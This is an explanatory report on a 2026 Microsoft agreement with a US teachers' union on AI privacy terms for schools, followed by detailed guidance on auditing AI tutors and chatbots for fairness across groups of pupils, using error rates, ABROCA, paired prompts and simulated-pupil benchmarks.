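On 9 September 2026, Microsoft became the first large AI company to accept a common set of such terms for US schools. The American Federation of Teachers, a union with nearly 1.9 million members, negotiated them through its National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI. The academy also polices the agreement, but it depends partly on funding from Microsoft, which together with OpenAI and Anthropic is providing $23 million over five years.

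The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) bars Microsoft from training models on data from students or educators, even with names removed, except to improve specific safety and security tools. This is stricter than California's law, which permits training on deidentified data. Microsoft must also report data breaches within 72 hours and let districts export their data for free. Its products must allow human review of decisions and exclude chatbot features designed to foster emotional attachment. The ban on fully automated grading, however, is a rule that the academy will teach to educators.

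A district can enforce the protections once they are in its own contract. It can then terminate for a serious breach that Microsoft fails to correct, and seek damages. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters that the standards would apply from 1 November to every school with a Microsoft contract, according to ABC News. But the agreement covers customers who have opted in, so a district should ask for the terms in writing. It can add them to a current contract without renegotiating the rest, K-12 Dive reports.

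The academy can also enforce the agreement, but it must give Microsoft a reasonable time to correct a breach and can't expel it merely because the repair is unfinished. Either the academy or a district may ask a court for an immediate order to prevent serious harm. The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave on 60 days' notice. The bans on selling students' data and on training models with it continue indefinitely, and the duties to delete data and report breaches also outlast the agreement. A district can add a sentence to its own contract to keep the other protections, such as human review, in force if Microsoft leaves.

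Some of the gaps are in the definitions. The agreement covers generative AI products that are "primarily designed and marketed" for education and excludes general-purpose office software, even when schools license it. An AI assistant in a word processor could therefore fall outside the protections. California removed similar wording, a known loophole, from its student privacy law in the same week.

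Microsoft may also use deidentified technical data to improve its products, but not to train generative models or profile students. Sparks cites research in which AI models identified people from supposedly anonymous data by combining background facts and writing style. None of those studies used student data.

The agreement requires certifications for security, privacy and AI management, although the union describes it as requiring third-party audits. Microsoft expects to obtain one of the certifications only by the end of 2027, and none of them would show whether a maths explanation is correct. Microsoft must also fund an independent, peer-reviewed study of how AI products in schools perform for different groups of students, but only the academy and the union can enforce that promise. A district therefore still needs its own clauses on audits and results by learner group. It should also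 set its own notice period, because the clause on new features doesn't specify a number of days, even though the academy's checklist mentions "required 30-day notices".

Josh Golin, who heads the online safety group Fairplay, told the Associated Press that the protections were meaningful but would work only if all the large companies signed (ABC News). OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing similar terms in September, while Google, the dominant supplier of technology to US schools, had not said whether it would follow. Golin also worried that schools would adopt a product because its privacy terms were good, although the agreement leaves open whether AI belongs in classrooms. In April, more than 250 child-safety experts and groups had called for a moratorium on AI in schools, partly because of problems the agreement tries to address (Fortune, 2026). Michael Mulgrew, whose New York union hosted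 the announcement, still supports the city's pause on student use.

### Small districts and shared purchasing

A district with 400 pupils can send a provider the same seven clauses as one with 8,000, but the provider may simply decline to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists describes thousands of US districts negotiating separately with experienced vendors, and suggests that states write model clauses, train purchasing staff and keep an optional list of approved products. Districts could still buy products that are not on the list if they completed a full review themselves. (Some countries go further and certify products nationally.)

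Common contracts already exist for privacy. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a US network of school districts and state alliances, publishes a standard agreement that lets a vendor offer the terms it gave one district to others in the same state. A small district can then sign a short form to get the terms a larger neighbour negotiated. These agreements mainly cover data, so districts that want audit access or results by learner group have to work together to add those terms.

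Sharing also gives districts better evidence. If 10% of pupils in a 400-pupil district are learning maths in a second language, the district has 40 of them, far too few to judge a 5-point gap. Twenty such districts have 800, and together the districts could run one paper test, pay for one auditor and negotiate as a single customer with 8,000 pupils.

Shared approval can also spread mistakes, because a bad check affects every district on the contract. The approval work may favour large companies, which is why the Federation of American Scientists wants states to help smaller vendors with the paperwork. A state reviewer also doesn't know whether a particular school will count the unit score towards grades, so each district would still have to decide for itself how consequential the product is, and reassess it if a school later starts to use the score.

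## Testing whether learners are treated fairly

The contract entitles the district to results for each group of learners every term. A fairness audit uses results like these to check whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups than about others, and whether chance could explain the difference.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor, or a district doing its own check, can work in this order:

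1. Choose one decision and the harm it can do.
2. Choose the groups to compare.
3. Obtain outcomes that show whether the decision was right.
4. Compute error rates for each group.
5. Work out how far chance could have moved those rates.
6. Compare the gap with a limit set beforehand, and act if the gap is too large.

The maths tutor determines when a pupil may stop practising a skill. The district considers stopping too early more harmful than unneeded practice because later topics build on the skill.

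Kizilcec and Lee want auditors to name the groups before the analysis. Some groups come from discrimination law, such as those defined by sex, race or disability, but others depend on the product. Fenu, Galici and Marras (2022), in *Experts' View on Challenges and Needs for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 136 researchers and practitioners in educational AI and found that teams often struggled to foresee which groups to consider. Only 6% of the people they contacted answered, so the survey may not represent the field. One respondent said that biases in education have complex causes that people must understand locally, which is a good reason to ask teachers. For the maths tutor, teachers might suggest pupils who read slowly or who share a device.

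Comparing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a gap that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The auditor can compare fewer groups or require stronger evidence for each gap.

The district's paper test goes only to pupils the tutor has moved on to a new topic. It can show who left a topic too early, but not who is still practising a skill they already have, so the auditor also has to test a sample of pupils the tutor has kept on a topic. School grades would be a weaker outcome measure because they can contain graders' biases, as Kizilcec and Lee point out. Outcomes also change when people act on a prediction. If software flags a pupil as likely to fail, and the pupil then passes with a teacher's help, the flag looks like a mistake in the records.

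The district's 5-point limit needs a rule for unclear results. Suppose that over several terms 500 second-language pupils and 4,000 others take the paper test, and that 74% and 82% pass. The gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 12 points (somewhat wider in practice, because pupils in one class share a teacher). The gap is almost certainly real, but it could still be within the limit. The provider therefore fails if it has to prove that the gap is within the limit, but not if the district has to prove a breach.

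Putting the whole burden on the provider would be harsh where a group is small, because even a fair product could fail for lack of pupils. The district could instead respond to an estimated gap above 5 points with extra teaching and an investigation, and withhold part of the provider's fee only if the whole interval lay above 5 points.

### Measures for a yes-or-no decision

Suppose the district tests 400 second-language pupils and 400 others on one skill, including pupils who are still practising it. A positive result means that the tutor judges the skill mastered. There are four possible outcomes:

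- true positive (TP): the tutor judges the skill mastered and the pupil has it
- false positive (FP): the tutor judges the skill mastered but the pupil lacks it
- false negative (FN): the pupil has the skill but the tutor demands more practice
- true negative (TN): the pupil lacks the skill and the tutor demands more practice

The usual measures are fractions of these counts. Most have a second name for the situation in which they are equal across groups.

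| Measure | Formula | Second-language pupils | Other pupils | Name if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p), the share who have the skill | (TP + FN) ÷ all | 200 of 400 = 50% | 280 of 400 = 70% | None |
| Positive rate | (TP + FP) ÷ all | 225 of 400 = 56% | 315 of 400 = 79% | Statistical parity |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 180 of 200 = 0.9 | 252 of 280 = 0.9 | Equal opportunity |
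| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 45 of 200 = 0.225 | 63 of 120 = 0.525 | Equalised odds, if TPR is equal too |
| Precision (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 180 of 225 = 0.8 | 252 of 315 = 0.8 | Predictive parity |

Calibration applies to the tutor's estimate before the cutoff turns it into a yes or no. Write S for the estimate, G for the group, and Y = 1 for a pupil who has the skill. The estimate is calibrated across groups a and b if, for every value s,

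P(Y = 1 given S = s and G = a) = P(Y = 1 given S = s and G = b).

In other words, among pupils with an estimate of 80%, the same share should have the skill whichever group they belong to.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In the table, for both groups, the tutor recognises 90% of the pupils who have the skill, and it is right 80% of the time when it judges that a pupil has mastered it. But among pupils who lack the skill, it moves on 22.5% of second-language pupils and 52.5% of the others. With the first two rates equal, this gap in false positive rates follows arithmetically from the groups' different base rates, not from a mistake in the tutor's design.

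In a group of N pupils, p × N have the skill, and the tutor correctly passes TPR × p × N of them. At a precision of 0.8, one wrong pass accompanies every four correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong passes for each correct one. Dividing the wrong passes by the (1 − p) × N pupils who lack the skill gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

With a base rate of 50%, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. With 70%, it is 2.33 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.525. To give both groups the same false positive rate, the provider would have to let precision or the true positive rate differ between them. The only useful exception is a tutor that never wrongly passes anyone.

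Chouldechova published this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), during a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk label. The software's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both were right, because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for the black defendants in the data and 39% for the white ones.

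An auditor therefore has to choose which measure matters most for the decision. For the tutor, that is probably the false positive rate, since it measures what share of the pupils who needed more practice leave without the skill. The provider could lower it for the other pupils by raising their cutoff, but more pupils who know the material would then have to keep practising. The district can also try to change the base rates. If clearer explanations helped 70% of second-language pupils learn the skill by the same date, the conflict between the measures would disappear.

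### ABROCA and its statistical weakness

The error rates above depend on the cutoff. A ROC curve covers all cutoffs by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a random pupil who has the skill than to a random pupil who lacks it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

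Two groups can have the same AUC even if the model works better for one group at strict cutoffs and for the other at lenient ones. ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, adds up the distance between the two curves without letting such differences cancel:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROCₐ(x) − ROC_b(x)| dx

Here ROCₐ(x) is the true positive rate in group a when its false positive rate is x. Identical curves score 0.

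ABROCA adds up absolute differences between the curves, so random variation raises it instead of cancelling out. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that was equally accurate for two groups and measured its ABROCA. The median was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. At 100 cases, even the bottom of the 95% range was 0.03, so a researcher could easily report a bias that didn't exist.

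*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposed a randomisation test to deal with this. The auditor shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates ABROCA each time, and counts how often the result exceeds the real value. If it rarely does, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real value.

The test reduces false alarms but often misses real gaps. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between two groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 cases. When one group made up 90% of the cases, the chance of detecting even a 0.1 difference was still low with 2,000 cases. Some published studies may therefore have found a model fair only because their samples were too small. Borchers leaves it to practitioners and policymakers to decide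 the smallest ABROCA that matters in practice.

Large datasets can show whether a small gap is real. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained four neural models on 15.9 million maths answers from 118,971 students on the Eedi platform. All four predicted the next answer less accurately for students eligible for free school meals or similar support. ABROCA was 0.018 to 0.023, well below the 0.08 that chance typically produces with 100 cases. But none of the 200 shuffles reached the observed value, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. An ABROCA figure in a vendor's report is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of learners.

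The most accurate of the four models had the largest gap. When Dang and colleagues removed the part that represents question difficulty, both the extra accuracy and the extra gap disappeared. Two standard techniques for reducing bias during training left ABROCA essentially unchanged whenever they preserved accuracy. Gender gaps were absent or negligible on Eedi but appeared in data from the Open University, where they remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons in three of the four models. A vendor's fairness test on another platform is therefore weak evidence about a school's own pupils.

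ABROCA also misses errors that don't change how pupils within a group are ranked, however much data the district has. Suppose the tutor overstates the mastery of every second-language pupil but keeps them in the same order. More of them pass the 95% cutoff too early, but their ROC curve and ABROCA stay the same. For a product already in use, the district learns more from the error rates at the actual cutoff.

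### Correcting a vendor's model from outside

A school that finds a gap usually can't retrain the vendor's model, but it can adjust the model's scores, and researchers have proposed many ways to do so. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these methods on data from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college uses software from a vendor to predict which new students are at risk of not finishing their programme, so that advisers can contact them.

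The researchers had no access to the college's actual model, so they built a replica of the same general type from 168,550 student records. They used about half of the records for training, a quarter for calibrating the scores and setting up the corrections, and the remaining 42,138 for testing. They then treated the replica as a product they could not open or modify. Five of the six corrections used only its scores, students' group labels and known outcomes, while the sixth also used the college's own student data.

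In this study, "positive" means predicted to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom the software rates as safe and no adviser contacts. A false negative is a student who would have succeeded anyway but takes up an adviser's time.

Before any correction, the calibrated replica predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. It wrongly predicted success for 56.3% of the international students who did not succeed and 43.8% of the domestic students who did not. The published rates imply that about 84% of international students and 66% of domestic students succeeded, so no realistic correction could have equalised every measure.

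| Correction | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Moves one cutoff for everybody | Accuracy hardly changed; share of struggling domestic students missed rose from 0.438 to 0.499 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Fits a separate adjustment for each group | Changed 23 predictions in the age test and none for gender or residency |
| Reject option | Relabels borderline cases by group | Widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students from 16 to 21 points |
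| Modification with bias scores | Flips predictions that look biased | Nearly equalised true positive rates for women and men; share of struggling women missed rose from 0.561 to 0.837, and of men from 0.406 to 0.734 |
| Bias mitigation | Estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then replaces some predictions | Share of struggling international students missed rose from 0.563 to 0.773 |
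| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a cutoff for each group so that about half are predicted to succeed | Brought positive rates close together but flagged about half of all students |

Bias mitigation went wrong because the researchers' version treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. There were fewer international students than domestic ones, so it changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the predicted success of a group that already had the higher rate. The published rates imply that about 580 of these were struggling students who would have dropped off the advisers' lists.

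The reject option used the same rule about group size. When McConvey and colleagues set it to favour the group with the lowest predicted success instead, the gap narrowed from 16.1 points to 8.6, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. The method called bias mitigation changed no predictions under the new rule.

Both versions of the rule treat a prediction of success as the favourable result. That makes sense for college admission, but an early warning system directs help to the learners it predicts will fail. An auditor should write down which prediction benefits the learner before anyone applies a correction.

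The correction that made positive rates similar across groups would have overwhelmed the advisers. Before the correction, the replica flagged about 8% to 25% of students, depending on the group, which McConvey and colleagues considered typical of what advisers can handle. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, flagging half would give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The correction missed only 8.7% of struggling international students, but it also flagged half of the international students who would have succeeded without help.

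McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the figures on a dashboard while the errors affecting learners stay the same or get worse. Their clearest example is modification with bias scores. A college that used this method and reported only the true positive rates for women and men would show almost no gap, while advisers would never hear about most of the students in trouble.

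The study has several limits. It covers one college, and the researchers could not check whether the replica's predictions match those of the real system. They wrote their own versions of the six methods and adapted some heavily, so a bad result may come from their version rather than the original method. They used past records, so no student gained or lost help as a result of the study. The college counts a transfer to another college as a failure, and nobody knows which students had already received support. The audit examined age, gender and residency one at a time and had no data on race or disability.

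The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about other products. The risk of correcting in the wrong direction probably does apply to them, because it can arise wherever the smaller group is not the one that needs help. After any such adjustment, a school should recalculate both error rates for every group and count how many learners the adjusted scores would flag. A contractual right to have the provider fix the model is more useful than permission to alter its scores.

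### When a group has 42 members

McConvey and colleagues also report results for students with "unknown gender", a category that combines non-binary students, those who declined to answer and those with missing data. Of the 42 such students in the test set, 18 succeeded and 24 did not (calculated from the published rates).

The calibrated model correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18, a true positive rate of 0.667. The reject option raised this to 13 of the 18, or 0.722, so the gain of more than 5 percentage points came from one student. Meanwhile, the model missed 10 of the 24 struggling students in this group, up from 7.

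Chance alone could easily produce such a difference. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% range of about 0.44 to 0.84 for 12 out of 18. McConvey and colleagues got 0.43 to 0.88 by repeatedly resampling the students. The true positive rates were 0.966 for women and 0.931 for men, so the model could be much worse for this group or only moderately worse.

Waiting for more data would not help this college. To narrow the margin to 5 points either way, it would need about 340 successful students in the category, or nearly 800 students in all. Its records from 2008 to 2023 contain 154. Several colleges could pool their results if they used the same definitions, but the category would still combine people who may have little in common.

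For a group this small, the auditor should report the counts and the interval, and call the result inconclusive. Someone with permission to see the records can also read all 24 cases of struggling students to find out why the software missed some of them. That won't give a reliable rate, but it may reveal a fault, such as a blank field that the model treats as a sign of success. The school should be careful about publishing the counts, since people may recognise a student in a group of five.

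### Mastery estimates that end practice too early

Kizilcec and Lee allow auditors to define groups by how fast people learn, which matters for a tutor that decides when practice ends. Corbett and Anderson, who introduced Bayesian Knowledge Tracing in 1994, noticed that it gave weaker students less practice than they needed. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, used simulated learners to measure the problem. They counted an outcome as fair if slow and fast learners reached the same level of knowledge, even if the slow ones needed more time.

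The slow learners had a 5% chance of picking up a skill at each attempt, and the fast learners had a 30% chance. The researchers fitted one model to a mixture of both and got a learning rate of about 10%. They then used the model to end practice at the usual 95% threshold and compared this rule with others.

| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners moved on without the skill | Fast learners moved on without the skill | Average unneeded exercises, slow and fast |
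|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 and 5.1 |
| The correct model for each type | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 and 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 and 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 and 9.8 |

A gap of 5 points on one skill adds up over a course. If a course covered 20 such skills with the same error rates, a slow learner would finish with an average of 1.1 skills unlearned, and a fast learner with 0.06. Even so, adaptive practice was much fairer than giving everybody the same number of exercises. To get the gap as low as the single model did, a fixed amount of practice would have had to include about 46 unneeded exercises per learner.

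Giving each type of learner its own model works only if the model describes learning correctly. In a second simulation, learners improved gradually, while Bayesian Knowledge Tracing assumed that they either had the skill or lacked it. When the software declared mastery, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right, and fast learners had a 60% chance. Separate models for the two types left the gap at 11 points.

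Doroudi and Brunskill nearly closed this gap with a model of gradual learning. But when they tried that model on learners who acquire a skill all at once, it gave the slow learners an average of 19.4 unneeded exercises, twice as many as it gave the fast ones. These results cover one skill and two invented kinds of learner, so they show how the unfairness can arise but not how common it is in schools.

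In newer work using records from real learners, Meng and colleagues found in four datasets that raising the mastery threshold did not reliably narrow the gap between learners with weak and strong earlier results. They measured the gap in up to five answers after each learner passed the threshold. In some cases it narrowed partly because fewer weak learners got that far, and those who did were the stronger ones among them. In the most unequal case, learners in the strongest quarter were 3.26 times as likely to advance as those in the weakest quarter. A higher threshold can therefore leave learners stuck on a topic that they would previously have left too early.

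Meng and colleagues compared existing records rather than assigning learners to different thresholds, so they cannot say how changing the threshold would affect a particular learner. They grouped learners by earlier performance, not by characteristics such as language or disability.

An overall average can also hide bias on particular skills. Stinar, Lee and colleagues studied this kind of estimate in maths software in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*. Dang and colleagues summarise the result as a small bias overall and a much larger one on individual skills. The district should therefore check word problems separately from plain calculations, as far as pupil numbers allow.

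### When there is no single yes or no

Much personalisation consists of small choices about content, pace and hints, with no single prediction that an auditor can mark right or wrong. The auditor can instead compare what learners received and what they could do afterwards. Meng and colleagues recommend looking at later performance, the share of learners who advance, and the amount of practice together. For the maths tutor, each of these measures can mislead if the district reports it alone. Lists of recommended courses and chatbot explanations need their own tests.

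| Measure for each group | Harm it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the paper test two weeks after moving on | Pupils leave topics too early | It rises if the tutor lets only the strongest pupils move on |
| Share of pupils who finish the topic by the end of term | Pupils get stuck | It rises if the threshold is too low |
| Exercises per topic, with the spread as well as the average | Pupils repeat work or get too little practice | A higher number may be exactly what a pupil needs |

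Meng and colleagues also tested minimum standards. One required at least 40% of cases in the weakest quarter to advance, and another required the strongest quarter to advance at no more than twice the rate of the weakest. In 81% of the combinations of model and dataset, at least one threshold met the standards they tested. Meeting the standards usually lowered their combined score for performance, practice and advancement only slightly, but sometimes substantially. They present the figures in the standards as illustrations, so a district would have to justify its own.

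Vendors may instead offer a comparison of learning rates, meaning how much a pupil improves with each exercise. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026) found that the estimated differences between students' learning rates were several times larger when the amount of practice was held closer to constant across students than in the full data. An adaptive tutor gives struggling pupils more exercises by design, so similar learning rates for two groups could partly reflect different amounts of practice. The district should ask for the median and spread of practice in each group before relying on the comparison.

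None of these measures shows whether pupils are better off than they were without the tutor. Suppose 60% of second-language pupils and 75% of the others passed the end-of-unit test before the district bought it, and 70% and 90% passed afterwards. Both groups gained, but the gap grew from 15 points to 20. Kizilcec and Lee report that most studies of educational technology found that gaps widened in this way. They distinguish equality, where both groups gain the same amount, from equity, where the group that started behind gains more. To check for equity, a district has to record pass rates before the tutor arrives, and preferably also in schools that don't use it yet, because the tutor's own logs don't include the data for that comparison.

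## Testing tutoring chatbots and verifying vendors' controls

Comparing error rates across groups of pupils works for the software that picks exercises, because each decision to move a pupil on is either right or wrong. The tutor's chat is harder to score, because two quite different replies to the same question can both be good. Testers have to decide what a good reply contains, send many messages and judge the answers. Some of a vendor's promises, such as deleting chats on time, need separate checks because the replies don't reveal whether the vendor has kept them.

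### Paired prompts

In a paired test, staff send the chatbot two messages that differ only in one detail, such as the pupil's name, dialect or disability, and compare the replies. A pupil's name has no bearing on what they need, so any consistent difference is suspect. Changing the dialect tests whether the chatbot understands pupils who don't write standard English. A disability can justify a different reply, so teachers have to decide beforehand which differences would help, such as shorter sentences for a dyslexic pupil, and which would not, such as giving that pupil easier fractions.

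Suppose the maths district collects 1,000 questions about fractions and writes a second version of each, with the grammar of a pupil who is still learning English. Staff send both versions from fresh test accounts so that the chatbot can't draw on earlier messages. Teachers then mark the replies without knowing which version of the question each one answers. They mark a reply as good if it is correct and gives the pupil a next step without revealing the answer.

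In 910 pairs, both replies are good or both are bad. In 60 pairs only the standard version gets a good reply, and in 30 only the other version does. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 910 ties. If the wording made no difference, the other 90 pairs should split about evenly. The statistic measures how far they are from doing so:

(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10

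The p-value is about 0.002, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in 1,000 tests. The gap is therefore almost certainly real, but it may still be small, because with 10,000 pairs even a gap of less than 1 point could produce a low p-value. In this test, good replies are 3 percentage points less common for the second-language wording, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 5 points. If 800 second-language pupils each send 20 messages a week, a 3-point gap means about 480 extra bad replies a week, or fewer than one per pupil. The district might tolerate this for hints but not for missed signs of distress.

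The 1,000 questions need to be different questions, because 50 questions each reworded 20 times provide much less information. Staff should also send some messages twice, unchanged, since a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time.

Changing only one feature of a test message is surprisingly hard. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a dataset of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. The workers had often removed swear words and made the sentences more formal, so a chatbot might respond differently to the two versions for reasons unrelated to dialect. Harvey and colleagues recommend collecting messages from people who speak the dialect or, failing that, using software based on linguists' records. They advise against asking a language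 model to imitate a dialect, because the model tends to exaggerate it.

Harvey and colleagues tried their method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with 720 prompts in six varieties of English. Rufus gave worse answers to prompts in less privileged dialects, and typing errors made the problem worse. When asked "this here jacket machine washable?", it offered links to other jackets, although it had answered the standard version of the question correctly from the product page. They also describe how to apply the method to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, but did not run that test.

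### Conversations with simulated pupils

Testing a tutoring chatbot with longer conversations can reveal failures that single messages miss, such as refusing to give the answer four times and then giving it. An auditor can generate thousands of these conversations by having a second language model play the pupil.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tests AI tutors with a simulated pupil in grade 8 or 9 who is poorly motivated, makes plausible mistakes and asks for help when stuck. Four tutors worked through 907 maths, 500 physics and 500 chemistry questions with this pupil, and a fifth, GPT-5 mini, worked through 30% of them. The pupil stayed the same, but the researchers gave the tutors different descriptions of its gender, immigration background, first language or family income. Each conversation ended when the tutor revealed or confirmed the answer, or after ten turns.

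Another language model judged every tutor turn, for example on whether it identified the mistake or gave away the answer. To check this judge, three researchers labelled 180 turns by hand, and its agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the question. A district that uses an AI judge needs its own teachers to do a similar check, because otherwise it will be relying on an unverified judge to approve the chatbot.

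Using simulated pupils also avoids experiments that might expose real children to biased teaching. But simulated pupils are not very realistic. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?*, a 2025 comparison of simulated and human dialogues, found that real students answer in very short turns, and that this pattern is less pronounced in simulated tutoring. A chatbot that responds well to a full sentence about denominators may respond badly to "idk" three times in a row. Testers can therefore use simulated pupils to find faults, but not to estimate how often real pupils will encounter them.

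### Bias in AI feedback

Two other experiments tested the feedback that language models give on essays. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models for feedback on the same essays while changing one sentence about the writer. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) swapped gendered words inside essays (such as "he" for "she") and, in a separate test, changed what the prompt revealed about the author.

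| Study | Models | Sample | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B | 600 essays from eighth grade | Words typical of feedback to English learners rose from 4.9% to 8.7% when the prompt described the writer as one; words typical of feedback to Black students rose from 1.0% to 2.9% |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3 8B, two DeepSeek models | 600 student essays | Male words changed to female: d of 0.26 to 0.29 in all six models; female to male: no reliable effect; author's gender in the prompt: d of about 0.2 to 1.1 in three models, none in the other three |
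| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, TutorRL 7B | 1,907 questions (572 for GPT-5 mini) | Average effect of up to 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration, both in physics |

Du and colleagues use Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The percentages from Tan and colleagues probably overstate the effect. They picked the 20 words that most distinguished each kind of feedback and counted them in the same feedback, so some increase was almost guaranteed. The words themselves are more informative. Feedback for supposed English learners focused more on spelling, verbs and apostrophes, and less on evidence and reasoning, although the essays were identical. Supposed high achievers got suggestions for developing their ideas, while supposed low achievers got corrections.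 When the prompt contained only a name, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

Du and colleagues measured how much two pieces of feedback differed in meaning, which can't show which student got the worse feedback. They also read examples and found more suggestions ("you could explore") in response to male cues and more commands in response to female ones. When they ran 300 unchanged essays a second time, they found almost no effect, so random variation is unlikely to explain the other differences. However, the test of the author's gender changed the name, pronoun and type of school together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

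Zhao and colleagues' scale runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means neither group does better, and they treat 0.10 or more in either direction as meaningful. But their measure leaves out ties, as McNemar's test does. By the same formula, the district's 60-to-30 split would score 0.33, even though the gap is only 3 points. They also average the sizes of the effects and ignore their direction, so with 100 untied questions, chance alone would give an average of about 0.08. The figures near 0.10 are therefore weak evidence. The 0.28 for first language is harder to attribute to chance, though it doesn't show which group the tutor served worse.

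A district can't assume that a more capable or more specialised tutor is fairer. In one comparison of models, Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest tutor, hardly reacted to descriptions of the pupil but reacted more to names in physics (0.21). A tutor trained specifically to teach well had a larger first-language effect in maths (0.14) than the general model it came from (0.07).

The district can remove one source of bias without statistics by asking what the provider tells the language model about each pupil. A chatbot doesn't need a pupil's sex or immigration background to explain fractions. *Guidelines for the Safe and Responsible Use of AI in Ed Tech* (Benner, Hensley and Garg, 2026) advises developers to personalise from evidence of learning or interests, not demographic data. Names and dialect can still reach the model through the conversation, so the paired tests remain necessary.

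These experiments tested comments and hints, not marks. To test grading software, staff can submit the same essay with two different descriptions of the pupil and compare the scores. This won't show whether the software is too harsh on the way second-language pupils write, because both copies contain the same writing. To check for that, the district has to compare the software's marks with those of several teachers who don't know who wrote each essay.

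### Safety scenarios for minors

Safety testers write messages that a distressed or misbehaving child might send, and try to make the chatbot respond badly. Benner and colleagues want moderation to flag profanity, threats, sexual content, references to self-harm, bullying, harassment and hate speech. For 11- to 14-year-olds, the district might add messages in which a pupil asks the chatbot to keep a secret, gives a home address or says the chatbot is their only friend. Testers should write some of these messages indirectly and with spelling mistakes, and spread others over several turns.

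Rori, an AI maths tutor used in over 90 schools in Africa, has several controls that can be tested. According to Benner and colleagues, the software first checks students' messages for profanity by keyword and answers any it finds with a prewritten message. An AI moderator then checks the remaining messages. If it judges one highly sensitive, the software stops the conversation, sends a prewritten reply and emails the company so that a person can look. The tutor's own replies go through the same process.

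Each step can fail separately. A misspelt word can get past the keyword list, or the email can arrive on a Saturday and go unread until Monday. Checking only the chatbot's reply would miss the second failure, so the district should also record who received the alert and how long they took to act. The test should also include harmless messages, such as "fractions are killing me", to check that they don't trigger alerts. A pupil who types that doesn't need a phone call home, and staff who get 50 false alerts a week will stop reading them.

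If the chatbot handles all 200 scenarios correctly, its true failure rate on such messages could still be as high as 1.5%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after n independent trials with no failures is about 3 ÷ n. This estimate also assumes that the scenarios resemble what pupils write.

### Accuracy, teaching quality and updates

A correct reply can be poor teaching. Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. "Good try! The answer is 5/6" is accurate and friendly, but it doesn't explain that the mistake was adding the tops and the bottoms. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) rates a tutor's replies on whether they identify the mistake, reveal the answer, make the next step clear, fit the student's earlier responses and have an encouraging tone. Teachers can apply the same criteria to a sample of chats. The sample should include right answers reached by unusual methods, to check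 whether the tutor treats them as mistakes.

Bellwether (2026), a US education organisation, warns that product demonstrations alone show little about a chatbot's feedback or whether pupils still have to think. The district should choose the exercises and wrong answers for the test itself, preferably from its pupils' old homework.

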